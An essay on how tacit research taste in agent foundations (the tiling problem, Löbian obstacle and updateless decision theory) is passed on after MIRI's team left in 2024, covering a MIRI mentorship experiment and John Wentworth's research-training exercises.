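# How agent foundations research passes on its unwritten knowledge after MIRI

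## What agent foundations researchers know but rarely write down

Agent foundations is a small, mostly mathematical part of AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Its researchers study what agents, goals, reasoning and trust are, and hope that clear answers will help make powerful AI safe. They use logic, probability and decision theory, and publish much of their work as posts on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The best-known team worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley until MIRI parted with it in June 2024. Newcomers now learn elsewhere, through mentors on training programmes, small fellowships, seminars, conferences or old posts.

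Most agent foundations theorems are publicly available, but the knowledge researchers use to decide which theorems to try to prove is much harder to find in print.

### A program that has to approve its successor

Suppose an AI system can rewrite its own code or build a more capable successor. The old version could easily approve the new one if it could work out everything the new one would do, but it can't do this for a successor more capable than itself. It instead needs to trust that its future self is pursuing the same goals without predicting what that self will do, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls Vingean reflection. Abram Demski, who lost his job when MIRI closed the team, asks in his August 2024 post *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* when one intelligence can trust another. Researchers call this the tiling problem because a property that survives every self-modification repeats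 over time, as a tile repeats across a floor. The question remains open, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) addresses a closely related one, the limits on what an agent can verify about a proposed change to itself.

James Payor works through a very small version in a May 2025 post, *Working through a small tiling result*. A program is either offered chocolate or shown the source code of another program and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants the program to take the chocolate, accept a wide range of successors, and make sure that every later program in the chain takes the chocolate too. A program counts as good if it takes the chocolate and so does every program in every chain of successors it could start. The obvious design accepts a successor whenever it finds a proof that the successor is good.

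This design fails when the program evaluates a copy of itself. The copy accepts any program it can prove is good, so to approve the copy, the original must prove for every candidate Y that if Y is provably good, then Y is good. Suppose Y refuses chocolate and is plainly not good. The original must then prove that "Y is good" has no proof, but Löb's theorem prevents this. Levine (2026) states the theorem for ordinary arithmetic in *Math for AI safety*: if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P", they also prove P. If P is the false statement "Y is good", the axioms would prove a falsehood. A program that reasons from sound axioms therefore has to reject its own copy, a problem researchers call the Löbian obstacle.

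Payor suspects the program failed because it was looking for one proof, of some fixed length, that all future proofs of any length are trustworthy, which seems too much to require. It might be enough to prove that each new successor will come with a proof of its safety. Under Payor's new definition, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in this same sense. The program now has to show only that the successors it accepts come with proofs, which is true by construction, so it accepts its copy.

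Payor then wonders whether the change is just a hack, calls it brittle, and points out that the new design still rejects a program that looks for a proof that a proof exists. He also notes that someone had proposed the same idea 13 years earlier.

The proof that the program accepts its copy is a result that any competent logician can check. Getting from a vague thought about proof lengths to a definition that supports a proof is a skill. The verdict "brittle" is a judgement of taste about whether the theorem is worth having. In the comments under the post, one reader objected that the new definition has many solutions, so the program would distrust variants of itself, but withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions equivalent. No such argument is available to settle whether the tweak comes close to what trust requires.

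### Three valid proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces proof with probability. Its agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility, and an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self given the chance. The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to in advance. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, specifying what to do on each observation, whereas UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately.

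The theorem for UDT 1.1 takes a couple of lines. Assume that the world is fair, in the sense that a policy's success depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Every self-modifying policy π has a twin, eff(π), that behaves the same from outside and modifies nothing. Fairness then gives

E(u | policy = π) = E(u | policy = eff(π)),

where u is the agent's utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and his co-authors call this "not very satisfying". The agent has made one big decision, which leaves no second decision for it to trust, and no realistic agent could compute its whole policy in one go.

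UDT 1.0 makes separate decisions but can fail to coordinate them. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. An agent that expects its other self to press red will press red, so it has a reason to rewrite itself into something better at coordinating. Any tiling theorem needs an assumption that rules out this problem. Demski and colleagues first assume that when a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its individual actions looks at least as good too. The theorem follows immediately, but they are again dissatisfied, because the agent now trusts itself only if they assume it believes its own decisions are good.

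They prefer a longer theorem for UDT 1.0 with five assumptions. In it, the agent knows that the UDT 1.0 rule will determine its later action but doesn't know which action that will be, much as Vingean reflection requires. They still object that each self-modification may change only one entry in the policy, a limit they call severe. They also object to an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires the agent to know how valuable its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

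This paper contains three theorems. A newcomer could learn about taste from the sentences between the proofs, and it's unusual for a paper to have so many of them. Even this paper has gaps, such as a footnote that mentions an earlier variation of the last theorem, which the authors judged inferior, and gives no reason.

When researchers publish such a judgement, people who don't know them can use it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up, addresses the assumption that has the chess problem. It allows the agent's estimate of its later choice to fall short by up to ε, and shows that the agent can then expect to gain at most ε by modifying itself. With learning, the average error shrinks to zero. One version of the argument gets this result by adding assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations depend on each other, and the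 proof can't settle whether the result is worth those assumptions.

Demski drew a similar distinction in November 2024 in *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work on tiling. A reader asked how far the work depended on philosophical rather than mathematical skill. Demski answered that several subgoals are just maths problems, but that new tiling theorems need new ideas, which require philosophical skill. Philosophical skill may be becoming even more important relative to mathematical skill as proofs get easier to produce. Levine describes an automated pipeline that writes machine-checked proofs of cooperation between programs that can read each other's code, a related use of Löb's theorem. He also asks which theorems are worth proving, which the pipeline doesn't help decide.

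### What kind of knowledge taste is

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave knowledge of this sort its usual name, tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) begins with things "that we know but cannot tell". For example, he can ride a bicycle but cannot say how he keeps his balance. He argues that we know such things only by relying on them while we attend to something else, so we are uncertain or ignorant of them in themselves. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) holds that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. This is close to a description of research taste. Here, tacit knowledge has a slightly wider sense than his and covers knowledge that a person shows in what they do but has not written down, or cannot.

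Knowledge that people have not written down differs from knowledge they cannot write down, and the sociologist Harry Collins, known for a study of scientists who tried to copy a laser, classified tacit knowledge by differences of this kind. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides it into relational, somatic and collective knowledge. According to the summary of Collins's book at Chicago Reference, relational knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort, and somatic knowledge is what our bodies can do but we cannot describe, like balancing on a bike. Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins locates it in society, whose members' brains connect somewhat like neurones within one brain.

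Research taste seems to be a mixture of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge. A fair amount of what surrounds it is relational, meaning that it could be written down but hasn't been. For example, Demski wrote in 2024 that tiling has many unpublished results and ideas. Someone could type these up, along with the reasons promising approaches died. Little of research taste is somatic, or held in the body like balance, though the feeling that an assumption is cheating does resemble balance in that it tends to come before the reasons.

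The largest part of this unwritten knowledge is probably collective. Whether an assumption is "too strong" depends on what other people have managed without it and what they want the theorem for, and the chess complaint is convincing only to someone who already accepts Vingean reflection as the standard. Such knowledge can dwindle when the community shrinks. When Demski wrote *Seeking Collaborators*, he knew of nobody else from the earlier tiling work who was still doing it. His paper with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport came four months later and Payor's post two months after that, so the work continued, but with very few people.

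An essay on the blog Nintil argues that people may be able to learn this sort of knowledge without an apprenticeship. It opens with a passage from the book *Apprentice to Genius*, in which a young scientist learns what makes a problem important from years of a mentor's "mumbled asides and grumbled curses". The essay proposes that a large library of worked examples, with their context, could teach much of the same thing faster. It presents this as a hypothesis with indirect evidence, and says the learner needs something to look at, like a chess board or a page of prose. A video of someone meditating wouldn't teach much. Agent foundations meets this condition only partly, because its papers contain the theorems but usually leave out the days of thinking that led a researcher to drop one assumption and keep another.

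### Intuition needs feedback, and here it comes late

The standard short definition of research taste on LessWrong, from the site's *Research Taste* page, is the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) and often mentors newcomers, defines taste more broadly to cover every open-ended decision in a project, from which problem to choose to whether an odd result deserves a second look. He includes both gut feeling and a conceptual framework, the explicit knowledge of a field that lets a researcher explain why an idea feels wrong and sometimes overrule the feeling. He also includes a sense of which problems matter to the field and enough conviction to get through setbacks, but warns that people usually become confident well before their intuitions are any good.

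Nanda thinks research taste is mostly learned, and he compares learning it to training a neural network. Intuition starts out poor and improves with data, where each data point is a decision and its outcome. Researchers get few of these data points. An experiment may give an answer within hours or days, but finding out whether a research idea was good can take months. A mentor speeds this up by supplying judgements that the learner would otherwise wait a long time for. Nanda advises learners to predict the mentor's answer before asking and, when the prediction is wrong, to ask what the mentor saw and repeat the reasoning back until they get it right.

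His examples come from a field with experiments, and agent foundations hardly has any. In *Agent foundations*, an August 2025 post, Alex Altair describes his working life as reading maths books, pacing around thinking hard, and trying to state and prove theorems. He finds it hard to imagine how an experiment would be relevant, because the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet and he is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. People call such a field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet agree on its basic concepts, problems and standards of success. In a posted dialogue, Altair and Elizabeth consider a modest definition of "paradigm" as a set of methods that people generally agree solve problems. Agent foundations has plenty of proof methods, but its researchers don't agree on which problems a proof would solve.

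One reader replied to Altair that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that we remember the exceptions because they make good stories. The reader added that we can already test theories of agency on humans and present-day AI models, so we have little reason to trust a theory about future systems if it doesn't explain anything about either. Another commenter listed concepts that came from armchair thinking, including Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments, and the critic answered that such theories succeeded only after experiments had corrected their mistakes. The critic has a strong case that the mathematics must eventually be checked against something outside it, though the armchair examples show that the check can come after the concept. The dispute changes little for a newcomer trying to acquire taste in problems, because until that check comes, no experiment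 will show that a problem was a bad choice.

The history of tiling illustrates the delay. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem for agents that reason by proof. Demski and colleagues recount that Stuart Armstrong pointed out the same year that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he gave no positive theorem. Demski and colleagues published sketches of such theorems in 2025. So it took twelve years to get preliminary results on whether the probabilistic setting was the better choice, and researchers still disagree. Demski says in the comments on his call for collaborators that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach. Payor, after whom a lemma in this area is named, expects that whatever works with probabilities can also work in logic, once people find some missing pieces.

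Demski writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secretive research lacks the feedback loops of public research, and his impression is that this slows the work significantly.

### How to tell whether taste has passed to a learner

Altair says the closest he gets to an experiment is looking for existing papers on his ideas or trying his thoughts out on other researchers. If correction comes mainly from colleagues, then colleagues also have to judge whether a learner has acquired taste. The test would then be whether the learner can, without the mentor, choose problems that experienced researchers come to regard as good.

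The phrase "without the mentor" is included because a learner who works well on an assigned problem has shown skill, perhaps a lot of it, but may have relied entirely on the mentor's taste. "Come to regard" allows for delay, because a good choice can look odd at first and a verdict reached in the week a programme ends is very unreliable.

Experienced researchers can share a mistake, and if Altair's critic is right about the field, a learner could pass the test by picking it up. They also disagree, as Demski and Payor do over logic and probability, so requiring everyone's approval would be too strict. It is fairer to require that several experienced people, preferably including some who never taught the learner, find the problem worth their own time. The result may take years, and most people who started in 2025 don't have one yet.

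Programmes can collect satisfaction ratings much sooner, and these measure whether participants enjoyed the time and felt that they learned something. But if Nanda is right that confidence grows faster than judgement, learners may give the highest ratings when their taste is least reliable.

Paper counts are flawed in a different way, because they record finished work but not who chose the problem. They would also count the two-line theorem for UDT 1.1 the same as the theorem its authors preferred, and would omit the work of a learner who spent six months finding out that a popular assumption was hopeless and then dropped it.

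For any way of teaching the field, it is worth recording who teaches whom and how many hours they spend in live conversation, even before it is clear whether the method works. It is also worth recording whether anyone responds to the learner's own choice of problem or only to their work on a problem someone else picked, and what the learner chooses to work on after the mentor has gone.

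## MIRI as employer and training ground, and its exit in 2024

For about a decade, working at MIRI was the obvious way to learn this kind of judgement while being paid. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first aim was to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. MIRI says it began focusing on agent foundations in 2013, and it kept a team on the subject until the end of June 2024.

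### Learning on a salary

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, described the job to potential applicants, so his account is flattering (Soares, 2018). He offered researchers the chance to pursue the research they found most compelling without writing grant proposals. Salaries were more flexible than people expect of a nonprofit. MIRI helped new staff move to Berkeley, and anyone who wanted to work on its most exciting projects had to be there in person.

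Soares also writes that many newcomers find MIRI's outlook weird or silly at first, but that it makes sense to them after months or years of it "slowly rubbing off on them". He recommends some books, some workshops, or just hanging out with people in or near MIRI. He acknowledges that this change of mind could also happen because everyone "got tricked by false-but-compelling ideas", and leaves readers to judge for themselves.

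MIRI hired people partly for their research taste, so its staff would have shared a taste even without training, and it is hard to tell how much MIRI taught them. Soares writes that MIRI used to require an extremely close fit on research taste, and that many of the staff already wanted to get the foundations of things right when they arrived.

MIRI met more people through short programmes. In 2018 it took 6 interns and 30 summer fellows. That year it also ran four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists, jointly with the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organisation that teaches reasoning skills. MIRI advertised the fifth Summer Fellows Program, held from 9 to 24 August 2019, as an extended retreat. It combined lessons in rationality, a broad introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety, and several days of research with MIRI staff on open questions.

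On 22 August the fellows had a whole day to write up ideas they had been thinking about, and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) collects the results. John Wentworth, who later designed his own exercises for teaching research skill, posted at least four pieces. MIRI picked out two of them in its *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019), one on abstraction and one on markets and logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. So the fellows worked on problems they had chosen, which is unusual for a two-week course, though some may have arrived with the ideas.

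For people who couldn't come, MIRI recommended a reading guide and a set of exercises on fixed points by Scott Garrabrant of the agent foundations team. Few people went on to jobs at MIRI. According to the same fundraising post, MIRI aimed to hire ten researchers over 2018 and 2019 and had gained two by late 2018.

Staff sometimes mentored learners individually. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher who works on how training shapes AI systems, started mentoring Adam Shimi and Mark Xu in 2020, and both had published research posts by the end of the year. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) also reports that many of the researchers lived and worked together in rural areas during the pandemic, and found that they got feedback sooner and changed direction more often. MIRI had long noticed that small retreats produced an unusual number of good conversations, and it now wanted a workplace where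 that happened every day.

### Closed rooms

In his 2018 post, Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", so results would stay private unless somebody decided to release them. He worried that a clear theory of how to aim an AI system might also help people build more powerful ones. He also thought MIRI was losing ideas because researchers who expected to publish, himself included, avoided a thought until they had worked out whether it was dangerous. They reported thinking more freely in rooms and at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything outside.

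Soares also expected substantial costs. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, have fewer chances to try out collaborators, and get less feedback from visitors and people elsewhere. He still predicted a significant net speed-up.

This affected the tiling problem directly. Soares mentions that he stumbled on a solution to the original version while working on something else. In a footnote, he promises a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and adds that he isn't putting much time into writing papers. Readers outside MIRI learned from the post that a solution existed, but not what it was.

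Soares defends the delay by comparing MIRI's half-confused thoughts to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes. Faraday understood electromagnetism through an intuition that he could pass on only in hundreds of pages of notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later put it into three lines of mathematics. Soares says most scientists can wait for the equivalent of Maxwell's mathematics. But the example is awkward for a policy of secrecy, because by Soares's own account Maxwell found the mathematics by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had kept his notes private, he would have had to hire someone to do what Maxwell did.

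Abram Demski came away with the opposite view about speed, though he acknowledges that some people at MIRI disagree with him about the slowdown. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* he complains about missing feedback and also says he couldn't see how secret work would do any good. People at MIRI always thought that if they came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but it remained unclear, at least to him, what that would be. He felt somewhat burned out on highly secretive work, though he still thinks some research should stay secret, roughly the kind that advances dangerous capabilities.

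Soares and Demski are reporting impressions, and both could be right, since Soares is talking about how freely ideas come and Demski about how soon somebody notices a bad one. Beginners have more bad ideas than experts and are worse at spotting them, so losing feedback probably hurts them most.

### Four hours a day, one week in six

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a dialogue by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023), documents one attempt at teaching inside MIRI unusually well (the first and last names are LessWrong user names). It covers Kwa's year there, from September 2022 to September 2023, and includes accounts from several teammates. Their group was separate from the agent foundations team. Kwa began with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023 from MATS, a programme that places new researchers with alignment mentors for about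 three months, and Jeremy Gillen came in May.

Soares mentored the team by talking with them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six, which averages a little over three hours a week if those were five-day weeks. The long gaps were the problem, because the team could follow a bad direction for five weeks before he saw it. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that would be a greater burden on him. Barnett thinks the team often lost several months to work that Soares didn't find promising, and that this was avoidable.

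Soares skimmed the dialogue and replied that it was missing some context. As he remembers it, Hebbar asked him to mentor the group, and he was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much personal attention. They settled for intermittent attention and gave it what he calls a "sad/grudging shot".

The team started with the "sharp left turn", the worry that an AI system's abilities will at some point carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does. It gradually moved on to studying how an idealised goal-directed mind would think. Kwa says the group usually took up a problem, found that it was intractable or not really what they wanted, and dropped it within a few days to a few months.

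Soares was trying to teach deconfusion, which means replacing a vague concept with one clear enough to reason about. As Kwa describes it, the researcher first finds two conflicting intuitions, for example that something is possible and that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away.

They practised on the problem of free will, using the example of Asher, who drives past a cliff on the way to work and doesn't swerve off it. Asher felt able to swerve, but if the universe is deterministic, Asher could not have done so. This seemed to Kwa like confusion over the word "could". He later explained in a comment that this answer is unproductive because simply picking a definition of "could" discards one of the two intuitions, and with it the chance to reach new insights, such as a better theory of how to make decisions.

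By the end Kwa felt a lot more competent at the second step, but he never learned the first. He still didn't understand how Soares came up with intuitions worth examining, and when teammates tried to share theirs, they seemed to him either dumb or inscrutable. Kwa regards the second step as basically normal research, for which he recommends standard advice such as Pólya's book on problem solving, so he could have learned that part from a book. Hebbar, who was more comfortable with open-ended problems, observed that one person can have enough sense of a problem to work on it and still be unable to pass that sense on to anyone else.

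Gillen had a better time, and he describes a fairly typical success. He wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that improves its beliefs about the world without changing what its goal means. He built the agent around a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilistic links between them, so that it could replace part of the diagram with a more detailed version and leave the goal alone. Barnett pointed out that this agent couldn't plan to collect evidence. Fixing that meant having the agent model its own future planning, which unintentionally led the team to Vingean reflection. Gillen says none of the insights were new to other people, but he came away with much more respect for the earlier work because he had run into the need for it himself.

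### What the year produced

Kwa says he is "pretty underwhelmed" with the output. The team never wrote the big explanation of the sharp left turn that Barnett says it had in mind at the start. Gillen agrees that the project failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment, but says he learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He especially valued the last few months, when Soares looked at the team's research and told them where it was going wrong. Barnett saw a step change around June 2023, when the team finally understood what Soares wanted from it, but he thinks this came too late.

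Some signs suggest that taste did pass on. Barnett can now say, with what he calls his "Nate-hat" on, why an alignment proposal will break. In September 2023, Hebbar was still working on a direction he had started around the end of June, which he says definitely wouldn't have happened without Soares. Hebbar's case is more interesting because choosing a good problem alone is harder than predicting a mentor's objections, but his work in that direction was then only three months old.

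Soares did respond to the problems learners chose for themselves, but they found his responses hard to read. Kwa once asked him what research outside the main direction he would approve of. Together they came up with two ideas, one about how neural networks transfer style and one about building a system with inspectable workings that could solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret. Kwa worked on them part-time for several months and made little progress. When he asked Soares for advice, he learned that Soares wasn't very excited about either. Soares recalls saying that he didn't see how such a project would help, but that Kwa should go for it if he felt he had something to learn, because following one's own curiosity was part of the lesson. Kwa seems to have taken this to mean that Soares approved of the research itself.

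Barnett suspects that Soares sometimes withheld his view of the right direction to test their research taste. He finds that partly fair, but thinks Soares should have told them about the test.

Kwa says the team also learned to voice less disagreement, because Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone's approach was mistaken. Kwa adds that he was afraid to raise many of his own objections. Neel Nanda advises learners to repeat a mentor's reasoning back until they get it right, but this only works if they are willing to make mistakes in front of the mentor.

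Secrecy also hindered the project. Soares withheld most of his detailed models because he thought they were close to insights that would make AI more capable. Kwa says the ideas Soares did share couldn't leave the group without his approval, though Soares wrote in the comments that their agreement left such decisions to Hebbar's judgement. Because the project was meant to teach members Soares's way of thinking, they could hardly tell which of their own ideas it hadn't influenced, so they mostly didn't share them.

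Kwa now thinks they were too cautious. In the comments he guessed a 15% chance that the mindset was useful for building AI and, if so, at most a 50% chance that it would spread through conversation, for a combined chance of at most 7.5%. Earlier he would have put the chance that it was useful at 45%.

When they talked to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who had once recruited for MIRI, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa says he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main one was that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for easy discoveries to remain. This fits Demski's argument about feedback, since an outsider's criticism late in the project revealed problems that months of internal work had not.

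### Whether beginners should attempt deconfusion

Kwa ended up sceptical of putting many resources into early deconfusion. He thinks people training a skill should pick problems they can solve at least half the time, and his team solved far fewer than that. He also argued that data usually beats theory. As an example, he says that John von Neumann reasoned from first principles that living things pass on hereditary information digitally, but it took crystallography to find the structure of DNA.

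A reader who had studied neuroscience disagreed, writing that the field has collected ever finer data for a century and still understands rather little, because theory usually tells people which facts to collect. Erwin Schrödinger's 1944 prediction that the hereditary molecule would be an "aperiodic crystal", for example, guided the search for DNA. Kwa added a note to the dialogue crediting the reply with important context, and said it had changed his mind about a similar argument he had made about Einstein.

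Gillen defended the work on more practical grounds. He found it odd that Kwa was frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, because turning vague confusion into concrete problems was a large part of the skill they were there to learn.

These replies are a decent argument that somebody should do deconfusion, but a weaker one that this team should. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience. Kwa concluded that the domain is "super unforgiving" and needs far more experience than the team had. He planned to move to areas with better feedback. Gillen planned to practise on similar problems, and Barnett was considering leaving technical work for communications and politics.

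### How the team came to leave

MIRI lost hope in two research programmes, about three and a half years apart. MIRI (2017) told donors that it had begun exploring new research directions that year while continuing to work on agent foundations. The new work needed engineers and a lot of code. One aim was to develop a foundation for optimisation that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that trains today's neural networks.

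In December 2020 Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory. His verdict did not cover agent foundations. MIRI's list of its most interesting public work that year included Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that doesn't take the boundary between agent and environment for granted. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

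The later loss of hope was about time, as MIRI explained in its 2024 strategy update. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed soon enough, and would probably put policy and communications before research from then on. GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and politicians and the public had responded to warnings about AI better than staff expected. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that MIRI could use its agent foundations experience to produce theory useful to regulators.

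A few months later MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown steadily more pessimistic that its work would yield significant results in the time available. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or having an independent group use MIRI's legal and financial structure but keep its own restricted funds. It decided that parting ways made the most sense, but didn't explain why it rejected the alternatives. A staff member said in the comments that MIRI's leaders didn't have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he considered its existence a net positive.

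A shortage of money doesn't seem to have been the reason for MIRI's exit. MIRI (2024) expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, and was recruiting for its communications and governance teams.

Before Demski lost his job at MIRI, the decision process took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. Grant applications and a job search followed. By August he had a page on Patreon, where supporters pledge monthly sums, and readers were advising him to add more expensive tiers. Six years earlier, Soares had cited freedom from this kind of fundraising as one reason to work at MIRI.

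In 2026 MATS lists Demski as one of its mentors and as an independent researcher still working in agent foundations. It is unclear where Garrabrant works now. AFFINE, which runs a month-long seminar for newcomers, tried early on to house the former team.

### Whether the expertise was worth keeping

People who share MIRI's view of when artificial general intelligence will arrive can argue that little was at risk. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was nine years. Research on tiling had taken twelve years to produce only sketches of probabilistic theorems. Kwa doubts that theory needs to get ahead of practical knowledge of machine learning. Soares and Yudkowsky go further and think that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human cognition first and leave the problem to smarter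 people.

Readers of MIRI's announcement saw a gap in its reasoning. MIRI wants to halt the development of advanced AI, and the benefit of a halt is that people can use the extra time. One reader asked why MIRI wouldn't want to sponsor research on problems it thinks somebody has to solve, and added that even enhanced humans would presumably want as much earlier work as possible. Another drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that this kind of research should be ready for a period when AI can help with it. After talking to the team, they decided not to publish the letter because they thought the researchers would be healthier in an organisation that believed in their work and let them control the budget.

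The argument from AI-assisted research has since gained a well-funded supporter in Resolution, which launched in June 2026 with founders from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They believe that theory allows more automation because it helps researchers better judge which automated directions are promising. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest grant in AI safety. The grant is good evidence of demand for alignment theory, but weaker evidence of demand for people who know the tiling problem, since Timaeus's theory starts from neural networks that already exist.

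The readiness argument seems stronger for the researchers than for their theorems. Published theorems would survive ten years of neglect, but a newcomer who picked them up during a pause would still have to learn which assumptions others had tried and why they abandoned them, and much of that isn't in print. The value of preserving this knowledge depends on the field's research taste having been good, and MIRI's leaders had come to doubt that it was, at least for the time they thought was left.

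### What the employer had provided

The researchers lost salaries that didn't depend on regularly explaining their work to strangers. Soares and Yudkowsky had vouched for the team, so it could spend years on problems while producing little that an outsider could quickly recognise and assess. Demski would now like people who think his work is important to pay him directly, so he doesn't have to keep justifying it in grant applications.

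Newcomers lost the chance to spend a long time in one place with the people who had built the field. Barnett needed about nine months with Soares before he felt he understood what Soares wanted, and few training programmes last that long. This chance was already limited, since MIRI had stopped trying to expand the team by 2021.

Demski also gave up the secrecy. In August 2024 he was experimenting with research calls that anyone could join. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, a project he ran in spring 2025 has ended, but its weekly meetings continue, and people who want to attend can message him.

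## John Wentworth's exercises for teaching research skill

Kwa's team depended on one expert who had little time for them. John Wentworth, who posted several pieces from MIRI's 2019 writing day, looked for a way to teach similar skills with less of an expert's time. He broke research into exercises that two or three learners can do together, most of them in an hour or two. Much of the skill is tacit, so the exercises also test how much of it a teacher can put into written instructions.

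In *MATS Models*, Wentworth (2022) describes the version of the training he ran that summer for his stream at MATS, the group of participants who worked under him. He trained about a dozen people, using three weeks of the three-month programme. The whole cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to MATS.

Wentworth had already tried about half the exercises on a single apprentice, Aysajan. As *The Apprentice Experiment* explains, he checked for basic technical skill and a compatible personality but otherwise avoided selecting for talent, because he wanted to create skill and not just find people who had it. He gave Aysajan a lot of freedom over what to work on, but in September 2022 he wrote that he should have assigned problems at first and worked on problem choice later. He had also realised quite late that Aysajan lacked the habit of thinking in examples, and decided that this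 habit should come before technical study.

### Where the information comes from

Wentworth thinks of research as a search through an enormous number of possible theories, almost all of them wrong or useless. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the number of candidates. Picking out one theory from a million therefore takes about twenty perfectly chosen questions, and the real number of candidates is far larger than a million. So he asks where a researcher can get that much information.

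Experiments supply a lot of information, but only to someone who knows where to look. A system with thirty on-off switches has more than a billion possible states, too many for anyone to try them all. Theory helps researchers choose measurements that would rule out many possibilities at once. Wentworth's example is Jason Crawford's history of the transistor, in which researchers noticed odd behaviour in semiconductors, came up with a theory to explain it, and built a device based on the theory. When the device behaved unexpectedly in some new way, they went back to the theory.

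Wentworth therefore prefers experiments that offer a way of looking at the system over those that only settle one hypothesis, which would yield a single bit of information. Such an experiment would show whether the hypothesis is true, false or confused, and might also show something nobody had asked about. In machine learning, he suggests computing the largest singular values of a matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. They can reveal whether a network squeezes information through a single dimension, and often other things too.

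Agent foundations has few experiments of any kind, so evidence that already exists matters more there. In an exercise called Existing Evidence, learners take a claim and ask what they would already expect to see in the world if it were true. For example, some researchers propose making AI systems safer by having them debate each other in front of a judge. The nearest familiar case is a jury trial, and Wentworth thinks the unreliability of juries is a pretty bad sign for the proposal. The exercise requires no new experiments, but its result depends heavily on the choice of analogy. Someone who thought first of scientific disputes might be more hopeful about debate.

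### A team of three

Few people are good at both theory and experiment, so Wentworth paired a specialist in each. He added a third person, the "distillitator", a word he got from Eli Tyre that combines "distiller" and "facilitator". A distiller rewrites research so that others can follow it, and a facilitator helps people explain themselves in conversation. Wentworth thinks both jobs need the same skill of keeping track of what someone else has in mind and noticing when your understanding of it has diverged from theirs.

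Wentworth limited groups to three people because he thinks that is the most who can actively work on the same thing at once. With more, somebody is usually just watching. The roles were loose, and he encouraged everyone to do everything some of the time. A theorist had to make sure the maths got done when nobody else was doing it, but didn't have to do it personally.

Wentworth considers experimentalists the easiest to recruit, because a record of machine learning work is decent evidence of skill. Theorists are the hardest to recognise, especially because most would-be theorists explain their ideas badly. The third role, the facilitator, would therefore be useful even apart from teaching, because a good facilitator could help other people see what a poor explainer is thinking.

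### Examples and frames

The exercise on prototypical examples trains learners to keep a concrete case in mind while reading or listening. A learner takes the abstract of a technical paper from an unfamiliar field, stops after each sentence, and describes a specific example of what the sentence might be about, guessing where necessary. A partner complains that the example isn't concrete enough. Wentworth says that "approximately 100% of people" are not annoying enough in this role, so he tells partners to overdo it.

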